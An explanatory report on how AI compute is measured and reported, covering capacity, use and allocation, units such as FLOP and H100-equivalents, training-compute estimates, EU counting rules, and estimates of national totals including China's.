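# Measuring and Reporting AI Compute Use: What Totals Show, What They Hide, and How to Report Allocation

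## Compute, who holds it, and why overseers count it

Compute is the computing power used to build and run AI systems. Governments, auditors and researchers use it to judge what AI developers are doing because they can count it, in arithmetic operations or chip-hours, and because few organisations own much of it. Most of the figures they have are totals for a country, a company or a data centre.

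A company's total compute can stay the same from one quarter to the next while its use changes in ways that an overseer (a regulator, an auditor or any other outside body with a duty to check) should know about. For example, the company could move half of the chips that answered customers' requests to work on its next model. Companies do move compute between uses. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that Google cut the compute of one team under the AI researcher Noam Shazeer in favour of another project, and that he left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. That cut need not have changed Google's total.

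### Chips, clusters and units

AI chips, also called accelerators or GPUs, are processors that carry out many simple calculations at once. Analysts usually measure a mix of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) defines a cluster as any amount of compute that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are in different places. Most clusters are in a single data centre, a building that supplies power, cooling and network connections, because distance slows communication between chips.

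The basic unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as the multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of such operations per second. A chip-hour is one chip reserved or running for one hour. A chip that spends half of that hour waiting for data still uses a full chip-hour but performs far fewer operations. Converting between chip-hours and FLOP therefore requires the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, the share of that peak the work achieves.

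### What the chips do over a model's life

Developers start work on a model with experiments, mostly training runs small enough to test a change in the data or the method before committing a large cluster to it. In pre-training, the model predicts what comes next in a huge body of text and other data, while the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its outputs) to reduce the errors. Post-training then makes the model useful through further training on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training program shifts the parameters towards what scored well. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that post-training typically needs much less compute than pre-training, but that was before developers began to scale up reinforcement learning.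 Evaluation, which tests what the model can do and how it behaves, also takes compute.

Inference is running a model to produce outputs. It is external when it serves customers and internal when it serves the developer's own work, such as when coding agents write software for its researchers. R&D compute consists of experiments, training and any internal inference used for model development. People disagree about how to draw some of these distinctions. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) classify evaluations and the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning as internal inference, while others would count those attempts as training.

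The training run that produces a released model can be a small part of a company's R&D compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other R&D. The estimate covers one company in one year, but it gives some idea of how much would be missed by counting only the compute for finished models.

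Whether more AI compute goes to inference or R&D depends on whose chips one counts. Sastry and colleagues said that most goes to inference, citing estimates of 80% to 90% from Nvidia and 90% from Amazon's cloud business. Those figures describe the broad market of a few years ago, which included search engines and voice assistants. The leading developers divide their compute differently. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference for its products in 2025, and R&D's share was larger in 2024.

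### Capacity, use and allocation

Capacity, use and allocation are separate quantities. For example, a company with a cluster of 1,000 identical chips has a capacity of 720,000 chip-hours over a 30-day month (720 hours). On average, 100 chips are idle, as spares or under repair, so its use is 648,000 chip-hours. Its allocation is how it divides those 648,000 chip-hours among purposes. In the second month, the company shifts its effort towards a new model.

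| Chip-hours | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| Idle | 72,000 | 72,000 |
| Use | 648,000 | 648,000 |
| External inference | 432,000 | 216,000 |
| Internal inference for model development | 72,000 | 180,000 |
| Experiments and training | 144,000 | 252,000 |

Capacity and use are the same in both months, but R&D compute, the sum of the last two rows, has doubled from 216,000 to 432,000 chip-hours, or from a third of the compute used to two thirds. Counting the chips or checking how busy they were would not have revealed this change.

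In practice, compute figures tend to mix the three quantities. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were operating. The second number comes from assuming that a chip starts work three months after it is sold, so it is a scenario, not a count of running chips. Idle compute inside a company is also easy to mistake for use. Dean and Larsen's examples are spare machines kept ready, downtime, and new racks that have not yet started work.

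A compute total can hide a shift in allocation even when it is growing. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Spending on serving customers more than doubled, but its share of the total fell from at most 44% to at most 27% because spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold. These figures are in dollars, and the number of chip-hours a dollar buys varies by contract and year. The direction of the shift is still fairly clear, though neither total spending nor serving spending alone would have shown it.

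### Who holds the figures

No one party sees all of this. A chip maker knows how many chips it sold and to whom, but it publishes little of that. Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI has to use analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending to divide that half among named companies. Sales records also do not show when the buyer installed a chip or how it has been used since.

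The operator of a data centre sees the building's power draw, cooling load and network traffic. These readings give a fair idea of how much equipment is running, but a much poorer idea of what it is being used for. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief on what outsiders could check about advanced AI, notes that power meters and bandwidth monitors cannot show what happens inside a computation. One site may also do work for more than one company. In a passage of SpaceX's share prospectus that Willison (2026) quoted, the company says it is training its own model, Grok 5, at the data centre Colossus II while renting capacity there and at the older Colossus to Anthropic.

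Cloud providers are better placed to track compute use because they bill for it. They keep records of each customer's consumption, along with basic technical data on how the hardware behaves. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that this is probably enough to tell how much compute a job used and broadly what type of job it was, such as large-scale training or inference. The provider would need the customer's code and data to establish which data went into training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

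A cloud provider is an imperfect source on a large developer's compute use because the developer rents from many providers at once (Anthropic's filing names Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI among others), and each sees only its own part. Providers also have their own interests. In its prospectus, as described in Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its suppliers, shareholders, customers, distributors and competitors. The warning concerns commercial risk, but it also gives overseers reason to be cautious about relying on a provider's account of a rival. If a developer owns its chips, there may be no outside provider to report their use. Heim and colleagues therefore count a company that supplies its own compute as a compute provider, so that it cannot escape a rule by calling its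 use internal.

Only the developer can say what a job was for. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many large companies already log and annotate their compute use by project, but there is no generally accepted standard for doing so, and records can be inconsistent even between divisions of one company. Fewer companies publish these records. In its filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and, according to Tom's Hardware, does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

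Governments have mostly seen only what companies chose to announce. Sastry and colleagues write that before an executive order of October 2023 introduced reporting duties, the US government typically learned of a new advanced model when the public did. Outside researchers fill some of the gap by inferring compute from power capacity, spending and press reports, but their estimates have large uncertainty. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 is about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The interval is wide mainly because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other businesses.

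### Why overseers count compute

Despite such gaps, overseers rely on compute partly because the alternatives are worse. AI development needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, and of these only compute is a physical thing that two users cannot have at the same time. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that follow from this or accompany it.

Large amounts of compute are detectable. A 20,000-H100 cluster that Amazon announced would draw more than 25 megawatts for its servers alone, and a load of that size needs permits and a grid connection. Some facilities could still be hidden underground or inside other industrial sites, and finding a data centre does not reveal which models run in it.

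Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, which nobody can do with a published algorithm. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with TSMC of Taiwan making roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Ownership has become concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An overseer can therefore cover most AI compute by dealing with those five companies.

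The remaining property, that compute is quantifiable, holds more strongly for capacity than for use. Sastry and colleagues say that one can easily measure, report and verify computing power. This is true of hardware, because one can count chips and read their specifications. Counting the computation that went into a model is harder, and they acknowledge in a note that measures of training compute are not fully standardised. A year later, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) still found no settled answer on which activities to count and how to report them. Precise definitions therefore matter most when reporting allocation.

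The main limit of counting compute is that it only stands in for what overseers care about, which is what AI systems can do and what harm they could cause. More compute has reliably produced better models, and Sastry and colleagues report that the amount used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010. Even so, they call training compute "only a high-level proxy" for capability. Better algorithms get more from the same chips, and a specialised model in a field such as biology or weapons may be dangerous with a small fraction of the compute a general one uses. Inference compute is an even weaker proxy, since a few requests from the wrong user can matter more than millions of ordinary ones.

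GPT-5 came out after GPT-4.5 and is more capable, yet Epoch AI estimates that its final training run used less compute. Including experiments, GPT-5 probably used more compute in total, since OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A threshold on final runs would have ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, while a count of all the compute behind each model would probably have ranked them correctly. Some of compute's weakness as a proxy for capability therefore comes from what people choose to count.

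Counting compute also carries risks. Detailed records can expose trade secrets and users' private data, and a government file of them would attract spies. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues would leave small-scale computing out of any such scheme.

### Three purposes of a report

How much detail is worth reporting depends on what the report is for. One purpose is to show an overseer who is training a very large model and where. The 2023 executive order, no longer in force, set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for a single model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which developers give notice before a large training run and compute providers check the notice before granting access. How a company divides the rest of its compute hardly matters for this purpose.

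If a company has agreed to limit the size of a training run or the share of its compute that goes to R&D, a report used to enforce that limit must also establish that the forbidden work is not happening anywhere, including on chips the report leaves out. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the auditor's task into checking that the visible compute follows the claimed allocation and checking that there is no hidden use. An error of a few percentage points may change whether the company is found to have complied.

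Overseers may also use a report to track shifts in effort, as the one in the opening example needed to do. Lifland proposes that companies regularly publish how they divide their compute among uses and have outside auditors check the figures. He calls this verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD). He wants AI development to slow down and sees the disclosure as a first step, a view he holds with medium confidence. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are less sure that slowing down would do more good than harm. If automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, though, they would want companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work, and only allocation figures could show whether companies had done so.

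People who share neither aim may still want the figures. For this purpose, consistency matters more than precision. If the company keeps its definitions fixed from one report to the next, readers can still see a twenty-point change in a category that is always overstated by five points.

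## Choosing a unit and counting the operations

The choice of unit can change how large each activity's share of compute appears. In the first month of the earlier example, the company spent 144,000 of its 648,000 chip-hours, or 22%, on experiments and training. Suppose that this work ran at 40% of the chips' peak speed and inference ran at 10%, because chips running inference often wait for data from memory. Measured in FLOP, experiments and training would make up 53% of the month's work. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compared one company's share of chip-hours with another's share of FLOP would see a difference in priorities that might not exist.

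### The candidate units

Besides FLOP, chip-hours and H100-equivalents, an overseer could use the megawatts a site draws, the money a developer spends, or total processing performance (TPP), which US export controls use to rate chips.

| Unit | Measures well | Measures badly |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | The work behind one model, whatever chips did it | Time that chips spend waiting |
| Chip-hours | How much of a fleet each use occupies | Work done, especially across old and new chips |
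| H100-equivalents | The size of a mixed fleet | Memory and network speed, which often limit inference |
| TPP | The power of a chip, whatever number format it runs | Work over a period |
| Megawatts | The size of a site, seen from outside | Operations, since some chips do more with the same power |
| Dollars | Purchases from a supplier that shares no technical data | Operations, since prices vary |

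Chip-hours are probably the best starting point for a report on allocation. Many large companies already log them by project, and counting them requires no estimate of utilisation. A company can combine hours from old and new chips by multiplying each chip's hours by its rating in H100-equivalents. FLOP is a better unit for a limit on a single model, because training the same model takes about the same number of operations on any chips.

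Money is a useful unit when technical records are missing. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* points out that a developer who buys answers from another company's model may not know how much compute they took, but does have the invoice. In other cases, spending is a misleading measure of compute. Human-written training data is expensive but needs no computing, and machine-generated data is cheap despite needing a lot, so the same project can look small in one unit and large in the other.

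### Two estimates of one training run

Nobody reads the FLOP of a training run off a meter. Developers estimate it, either from the model or from the hardware.

The estimate from the model applies to dense transformers, the standard type of language model in the version where every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or a piece of one):

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

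The six comes from two steps. Running the model forwards takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter, takes about four.

The estimate from the hardware is:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

The European Commission (2025) gives both formulas in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models. Developers may use either, or another method, if they judge the result accurate to within 30%.

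Take an invented run. A developer trains a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The run occupies 8,000 H100s for 30 days. At 989 trillion FLOP/s each, these chips could have performed 2.05 × 10^25 operations in that time. Counters built into the chips show that they ran at 40% of peak, which makes 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 30% more than the estimate from the model. The gap might break down like this:

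| Component | FLOP (× 10^24) |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 6.3 |
| Attention | 0.3 |
| Steps repeated after crashes | 0.1 |
| Recomputation | 1.5 |
| Operations the chips performed | 8.2 |

Attention is the part of the model that relates the tokens of a text to one another. The compute it needs grows with the length of the text, so a formula based only on parameters leaves it out, though the omission is usually small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, compares the simple formula with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Crashes also have little effect. Chips failed about every three hours during the training of Llama 3, but Erben and colleagues put the loss of utilisation at only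 about 1%. Recomputation, which the next part explains, can have a much larger effect.

If the developer had used its own utilisation figure, the two estimates might have matched exactly without confirming each other, because developers usually calculate the figure they report, model FLOP utilisation (MFU), from the first formula. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, takes six operations per active parameter for each token and compares the resulting speed with the chip's peak. In the invented run this method gives 31%, and putting 31% into the hardware formula simply returns 6.3 × 10^24. An auditor who wants an independent check needs utilisation from the chips' counters. The auditor should also ask how the figure is defined, because many monitoring tools use "GPU utilisation" for the share of time in which a chip was doing any work, which can be 100% even when the chip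 runs at 30% of its peak speed.

Where nobody has measured utilisation, the hardware estimate is only as accurate as the assumed figure. One of the European Commission's examples, an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters, used 370,000 H100 GPU-hours. The guidelines assume 50% utilisation and arrive at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. For the formula based on parameters and tokens to give the same result, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the highest count for any other language model on the Commission's list. If it was trained on that highest count, 36 trillion tokens, utilisation was about 16%. The hours may also include other work, such as running a larger model to teach this one, but in either case 50% looks too high for the training itself.

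Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range of utilization for language models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for steady-state pre-training and 18% when the average includes the slow steps after restarts. Using 21% for the whole run would overstate its compute by about a sixth.

In practice the two methods disagree by more than the Commission's margin. Erben and colleagues report a difference of about 1.4 times across 23 models whose developers had published enough detail. Those estimates rest on public information, so a developer with complete logs should do better. Their study suggests taking the harmonic mean of the two results, an average that leans towards the lower one. That makes sense if both methods estimate the same quantity with independent errors. But if only one includes recomputation, the average measures neither quantity, and explaining the gap would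 be more useful.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so a developer using the formula based on parameters must count only the active ones. If a model has a trillion parameters and 50 billion are active, using the total would overstate the compute twentyfold.

Some models have the opposite problem because they use the same parameters several times per token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes one such model, trained on 795 billion tokens in 21 sessions of up to 12 hours. At the reported speed of 52 to 64 trillion FLOP/s on each of 4,096 GPUs, training took at most about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 300 billion FLOP per token. A dense model that used that many per token would have 50 billion parameters. This model had far fewer, and its developers could train it without splitting it across GPUs.

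### Model FLOP and hardware FLOP

The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass uses. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them later.

*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) distinguishes the two resulting counts. Model FLOP are the operations the model's design requires, whatever the hardware. Hardware FLOP are the operations the chips perform, including repeated ones. Recomputing every activation adds a forward pass, which raises the hardware count by about a third, from six operations per parameter per token to about eight. Recomputing only selected activations adds far fewer operations. For a model with 22 billion parameters, the paper reports utilisation of 41.5% in model FLOP and 43.7% in hardware FLOP, a relative difference of about 5%.

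*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a larger gap, found while training an image and video generation model on 256 Nvidia GB200 chips. The training software reported 26% utilisation, while the chips' counters showed 34%. The engineers had expected a difference of one or two percentage points. They found that the software's formula left out recomputation. The ratio of the two figures, 1.31, is close to what a full extra forward pass would produce.

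This matters when an overseer compares a declared run with the capacity of the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example in which a developer declares a run of 10^25 FLOP, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because of recomputation. The declaration is honest, but it leaves 5 × 10^24 operations apparently unaccounted for, enough for a secret run half the size of the declared one. The overseer may accuse an honest developer by ignoring recomputation, or miss a real violation by accepting it as an excuse for any gap. A full extra forward pass adds only a third to the declared count, so an auditor in this case should ask what accounts for the rest of the gap.

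Model FLOP are fairer for comparing models with a threshold, because hardware FLOP would make a developer short of memory seem to have trained a larger model than a rival with the same design and data. Hardware FLOP are the right count for comparing compute use with capacity. If a developer reports both counts and how it calculated each, the auditor doesn't have to guess.

### Number formats and mixed chips

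Chips can work with 16-bit numbers or with less precise 8-bit ones. Erben and colleagues say that 8-bit formats typically double a chip's peak speed. If a developer switches its training from 16 to 8 bits and keeps utilisation the same, it gets about twice as many FLOP from the same chip-hours. A report in FLOP would show training roughly doubling, even though the developer had moved no chips to it.

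The European Commission wants developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues recommend the same rule because precision makes only a marginal difference to the capability of models trained with the same number of FLOP. A developer that estimates the count from a chip's peak speed must still use the peak for the format it trained in. If training used several formats on the same chip, Erben and colleagues would use the peak for the smallest format, which they acknowledge may overstate the total.

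TPP avoids the jump by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the format. The H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, in 16-bit format. In 8-bit format it is twice as fast with half the bits, so the score stays the same. If a chip's scores differ between formats, the export rules take the highest. TPP works well for rating hardware, but converting a TPP score into FLOP requires knowing which format the chip ran.

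Conversion to H100-equivalents also depends on the format. In 16-bit format, the Commission puts the older A100 at about 300 trillion FLOP/s, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 2,250 trillion for the newer B300. A fleet of 1,000 A100s, 1,000 H100s and 1,000 B300s therefore amounts to about 300 + 1,000 + 2,280 = 3,580 H100-equivalents. At 8-bit speeds, the A100s would count for only about 150, because the H100's speed doubles and the A100 has no 8-bit floating-point format. A company that changes its conversion format between reports therefore changes the reported size of its older fleet.

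For a run on several types of chip, the European Commission lets developers use an average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type. Averaging utilisation in the same way can also cause large errors. Suppose a run uses equal numbers of A100s at 50% utilisation and B300s at 20%. Each pair of chips performs 150 + 450 = 600 trillion operations per second. The average peak is 1,275 trillion per chip and the simple average of utilisation is 35%, which gives 893 trillion per pair, almost 50% more than the true figure. Developers can avoid this error by calculating the operations for each type of chip separately and adding the results.

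### What belongs in the count

Even a perfect measurement leaves open which work belongs to a model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* proposes seven rules for anyone who sets a standard:

1. Count all the costs and compute that a project used.
2. Leave out what went into open resources that the developer obtained for free.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
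4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are not practical.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set independent thresholds for cost and for compute.
7. Update the thresholds and the standards regularly.

The Commission's guidelines are the most important official attempt to settle the same questions. As the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page explains, they do not bind developers legally but will guide enforcement, for which the Commission has had powers since 2 August 2026. The amendments to the AI Act in July 2026 did not suspend the duties on these models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. (A later section covers what crossing a threshold entails.)

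For ordinary general-purpose models, the guidelines count only the compute that directly updates parameters. The test for systemic risk uses a cumulative count, which in principle includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Even this wider count often differs from the seven rules.

| Activity | *Practical Principles* | European Commission, cumulative count |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs and exploratory research | Count, with some grey areas | Leave out if only people learned from them |
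| Recomputation | Count | Leave out |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count | Count, including rejected samples |
| Training a private teacher model | Count | Leave out |
| Evaluations of capability | Count | Leave out |
| Fine-tuning only for safety | Leave out | Count |
| Open model as a starting point | Usually leave out | Count |

Discarded work is probably the largest item in dispute. The developers of the model that reuses its parameters, for instance, made two failed attempts before the successful run. *Practical Principles* would include such attempts because developers often train several versions and keep the best. The Commission leaves out compute that improved the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", which seems to cover most failed attempts. The difference can be large, since final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending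 in 2024. The dispute over recomputation usually concerns a third at most.

Some proposed hardware would build the narrow answer into the measurement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure processor next to each chip that attaches a receipt to every intermediate result, recording how many operations went into it. Adding up the receipts behind the final parameters gives the compute that contributed to the model, if the system counts shared work only once. This total excludes runs whose results did not go into the model, so it would suit the Commission's method but could not show how much compute a company used for research.

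Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can increase a total several times over. Under the Commission's rule, if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for generating all 100 counts. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the generating model is as large as the one being trained and the developer keeps one token in ten, each token kept requires about 20 operations per parameter for generation, including the discarded tokens, and six for training. Generation then accounts for more than three quarters of the compute. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, since developers may be unable to tell it from other public data.

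Erben and colleagues would go further and leave out all reusable synthetic data, so that a developer who generates data and one who buys it get the same treatment. They would count the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, because these depend on the model's current state and another developer could not easily reuse them. This distinction is reasonable for a threshold on one model. In a company's allocation report, however, leaving out data generation would hide a large use of its chips.

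Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, raises a similar problem. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its model V3. *Practical Principles* objects that this figure left out the cost of the teacher, R1, which contributed much to V3's capabilities. The Commission would also leave out a teacher's training, though it does count the operations a teacher uses to generate private data. If a company trains one teacher and uses it for ten smaller models, counting the teacher's training in full for each would exaggerate the company's total. A report can avoid this by listing the teacher's training once, on its own line.

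Both approaches count ordinary fine-tuning but differ on fine-tuning that only makes a model safer, such as teaching it to refuse criminal requests. *Practical Principles* would exempt this work so that a compute limit does not discourage it, and would require developers to justify each exemption to an auditor. Erben and colleagues oppose any exemption for safety, arguing that such techniques can also improve capability and that the line between the two is hard to draw. Their objection is strong when a developer is close to a threshold and has a reason to relabel its work as safety.

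The seven rules are more lenient than the Commission on open models. *Practical Principles* would normally ignore the compute behind a model that anyone can download, because the model's origins are often hard to trace and its capabilities are already available to everyone. It suggests an exception for resources that the same developer released shortly before, for example within six months. The Commission counts the compute behind any existing parameters that a developer builds into a new model. If a developer combined ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, the Commission would count at least 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, although they acknowledge that this could let a developer hide compute in the smaller ones.

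The gap is narrower on the remaining rules, which concern procedure. The Commission sets a 30% margin for "reasonable estimates" and expects developers to document their assumptions, method and uncertainties, but it does not ask for a full itemised account. It promises to review the guidelines when experience makes that necessary, whereas *Practical Principles* suggests a fixed schedule, such as every three or six months.

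Of the seven rules, itemised reporting is the most useful for tracking allocation. If a company separately lists the compute used for failed runs, synthetic data, teacher models, safety work and recomputation, a reader can calculate either the Commission's total or the broader one from the same records, and recalculate earlier years when the rules change.

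## Adding up compute for a country or a company

No public register lists the world's AI chips, so analysts estimate totals from evidence that companies and governments produced for other purposes. In 2023 no country had data on its own AI compute capacity, according to the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence*. Several estimates now exist, but they use different evidence and often count different chips.

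### Where the numbers come from

Sales records cover the most chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* combines earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and press reports to estimate how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or delivered. When Epoch AI divides Nvidia's revenue among named buyers, it corrects for discounts. If large buyers take half of the chips and pay 10% less than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys about 6% more chips than the average price implies.

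Sales figures are least reliable for showing when chips come into use. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers chips, often to a firm that assembles servers, and the chips may then sit unused for weeks or months.

A survey of data centres gives a closer estimate of what companies have installed. Epoch AI finds sites through announcements, news reports and databases, then uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate each site's power and chips. At Colossus 2, for example, its satellite-based model suggested that only the first 110,000 GPUs were in place in January 2026. SpaceX had published a capacity for the end of March but none for the end of 2025. The method works much better for a few huge sites than for a company that rents some racks in each of fifty buildings.

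Companies sometimes state their own capacity, but in different units. OpenAI has reported gigawatts, while Tesla has reported H100-equivalents without explaining its conversion. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, reported both chips and megawatts for 2022 to 2024, which makes its figures useful for checking those of other companies. One can also estimate a company's compute from its reported spending on cloud services, if one knows roughly what it pays per chip-hour.

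### Territory, ownership and use

A chip can sit in one country, belong to a company from another and do work for a customer in a third. A national total therefore needs a rule for which chips to include. Suppose that the following chips have some connection to country A:

| Chips | H100-equivalents | On A's territory | Owned by A's companies | Used by A's companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In A, owned and used by A's companies | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
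| In A, owned and used by foreign companies | 100,000 | 100,000 | – | – |
| Abroad, owned and used by A's companies | 50,000 | – | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Abroad, rented by A's companies from foreign owners | 300,000 | – | – | 300,000 |
| Total | | 500,000 | 450,000 | 750,000 |

Without the rented foreign capacity, the total by use would fall to 450,000, the same as the total by ownership.

The total by territory is best for an overseer who may need to inspect buildings. The total by use is better for judging how much AI development A's companies can do, and the total by ownership shows how much compute they could rent out or withhold. If countries choose different rules, some compute can be counted twice and some missed. For example, if A reports by use and its neighbours report by territory, the 350,000 H100-equivalents that A's companies use abroad appear in two national totals, and the 100,000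 that foreign companies run in A appear in none.

### How much compute China has

China is the best real example because Chinese companies use so much capacity outside the country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, adds up compute from four sources.

| Source | Median, H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
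| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its territory and uses about 2.8 million. The total it owns is probably in between, because Chinese companies built some of the foreign clusters they use and rent the rest, but the estimate does not separate built clusters from rented ones. Remote access is the largest item in the estimate and the one Zakaria trusts least. He started from known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and multiplied by a factor to account for unreported ones.

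Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled compute higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates. The first starts with court cases and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents left legitimate supply chains. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each handles, and gives 700,000. The main unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which the model allows to range from 10% to 80%. I think the combined interval is somewhat too narrow, because it comes from averaging two estimates that could share errors.

 

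The same report implies that China had imported legally or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which brings Epoch AI's total by territory to about 1.9 million. ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million is close only because two differences cancel out. ChinaTalk counts about 200,000 fewer smuggled H100-equivalents but includes about 200,000 from smaller Chinese chip makers, such as Alibaba's T-Head, that Epoch AI's ownership data does not cover. ChinaTalk took most of its counts for the remaining chips from Epoch AI, so their agreement on those chips is weak evidence that the counts are right.

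A second estimate for ChinaTalk, by Nick Corvino, is a better check. Without seeing Zakaria's number, he estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for the work they do and also reached about 2.8 million. He considers his method the less precise of the two and warns that both could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

China's share of the world total also depends on the counting rule. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites earlier Epoch AI estimates of roughly 15% for China and 70% for the United States. By ChinaTalk's figures, China has 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 if chips are counted by use, but only 9% if they are counted by territory. The American share also depends on the rule, because American cloud companies own many chips in other countries.

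### Official figures

China's government publishes the country's capacity for "intelligent computing" (its term for AI computing) in EFLOPS, or 10^18 operations per second. Reported capacity rose from the equivalent of 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 (CCPIT, *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*, 2026) to 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March 2026 (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026) and 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June (*China plans to quadruple computing power for AI*).

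According to CGTN (2026), the March figure refers to 16-bit operations. If the earlier figure uses the same format, China had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. This is a little below the outside estimates for Chinese territory and well within their error ranges. The official figures have no error ranges, and it is unclear how many smuggled chips they include.

Older official figures do not belong in the same series as Tao's. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) put intelligent computing capacity at 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, while Tao gives 788 EFLOPS for June 2025. Capacity cannot plausibly have grown almost ninefold in six months. The two figures probably use different number formats. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives China's computing target for 2025 in 32-bit operations, and AI chips perform far fewer of these per second than operations in shorter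 formats.

The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) has a similar mismatch in its headline. The comparison is with the Top500, a list of supercomputers whose owners choose to submit results from a 64-bit test. Most AI data centres are not on the list.

Official capacity is also a poor guide to how much compute is used. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* argues that competition between local governments led to speculative building and left many Chinese data centres idle. The government may not know how busy they all are, because its national monitoring platform had connected 1.37 million PFLOPS, or 73% of the March total, according to CGTN.

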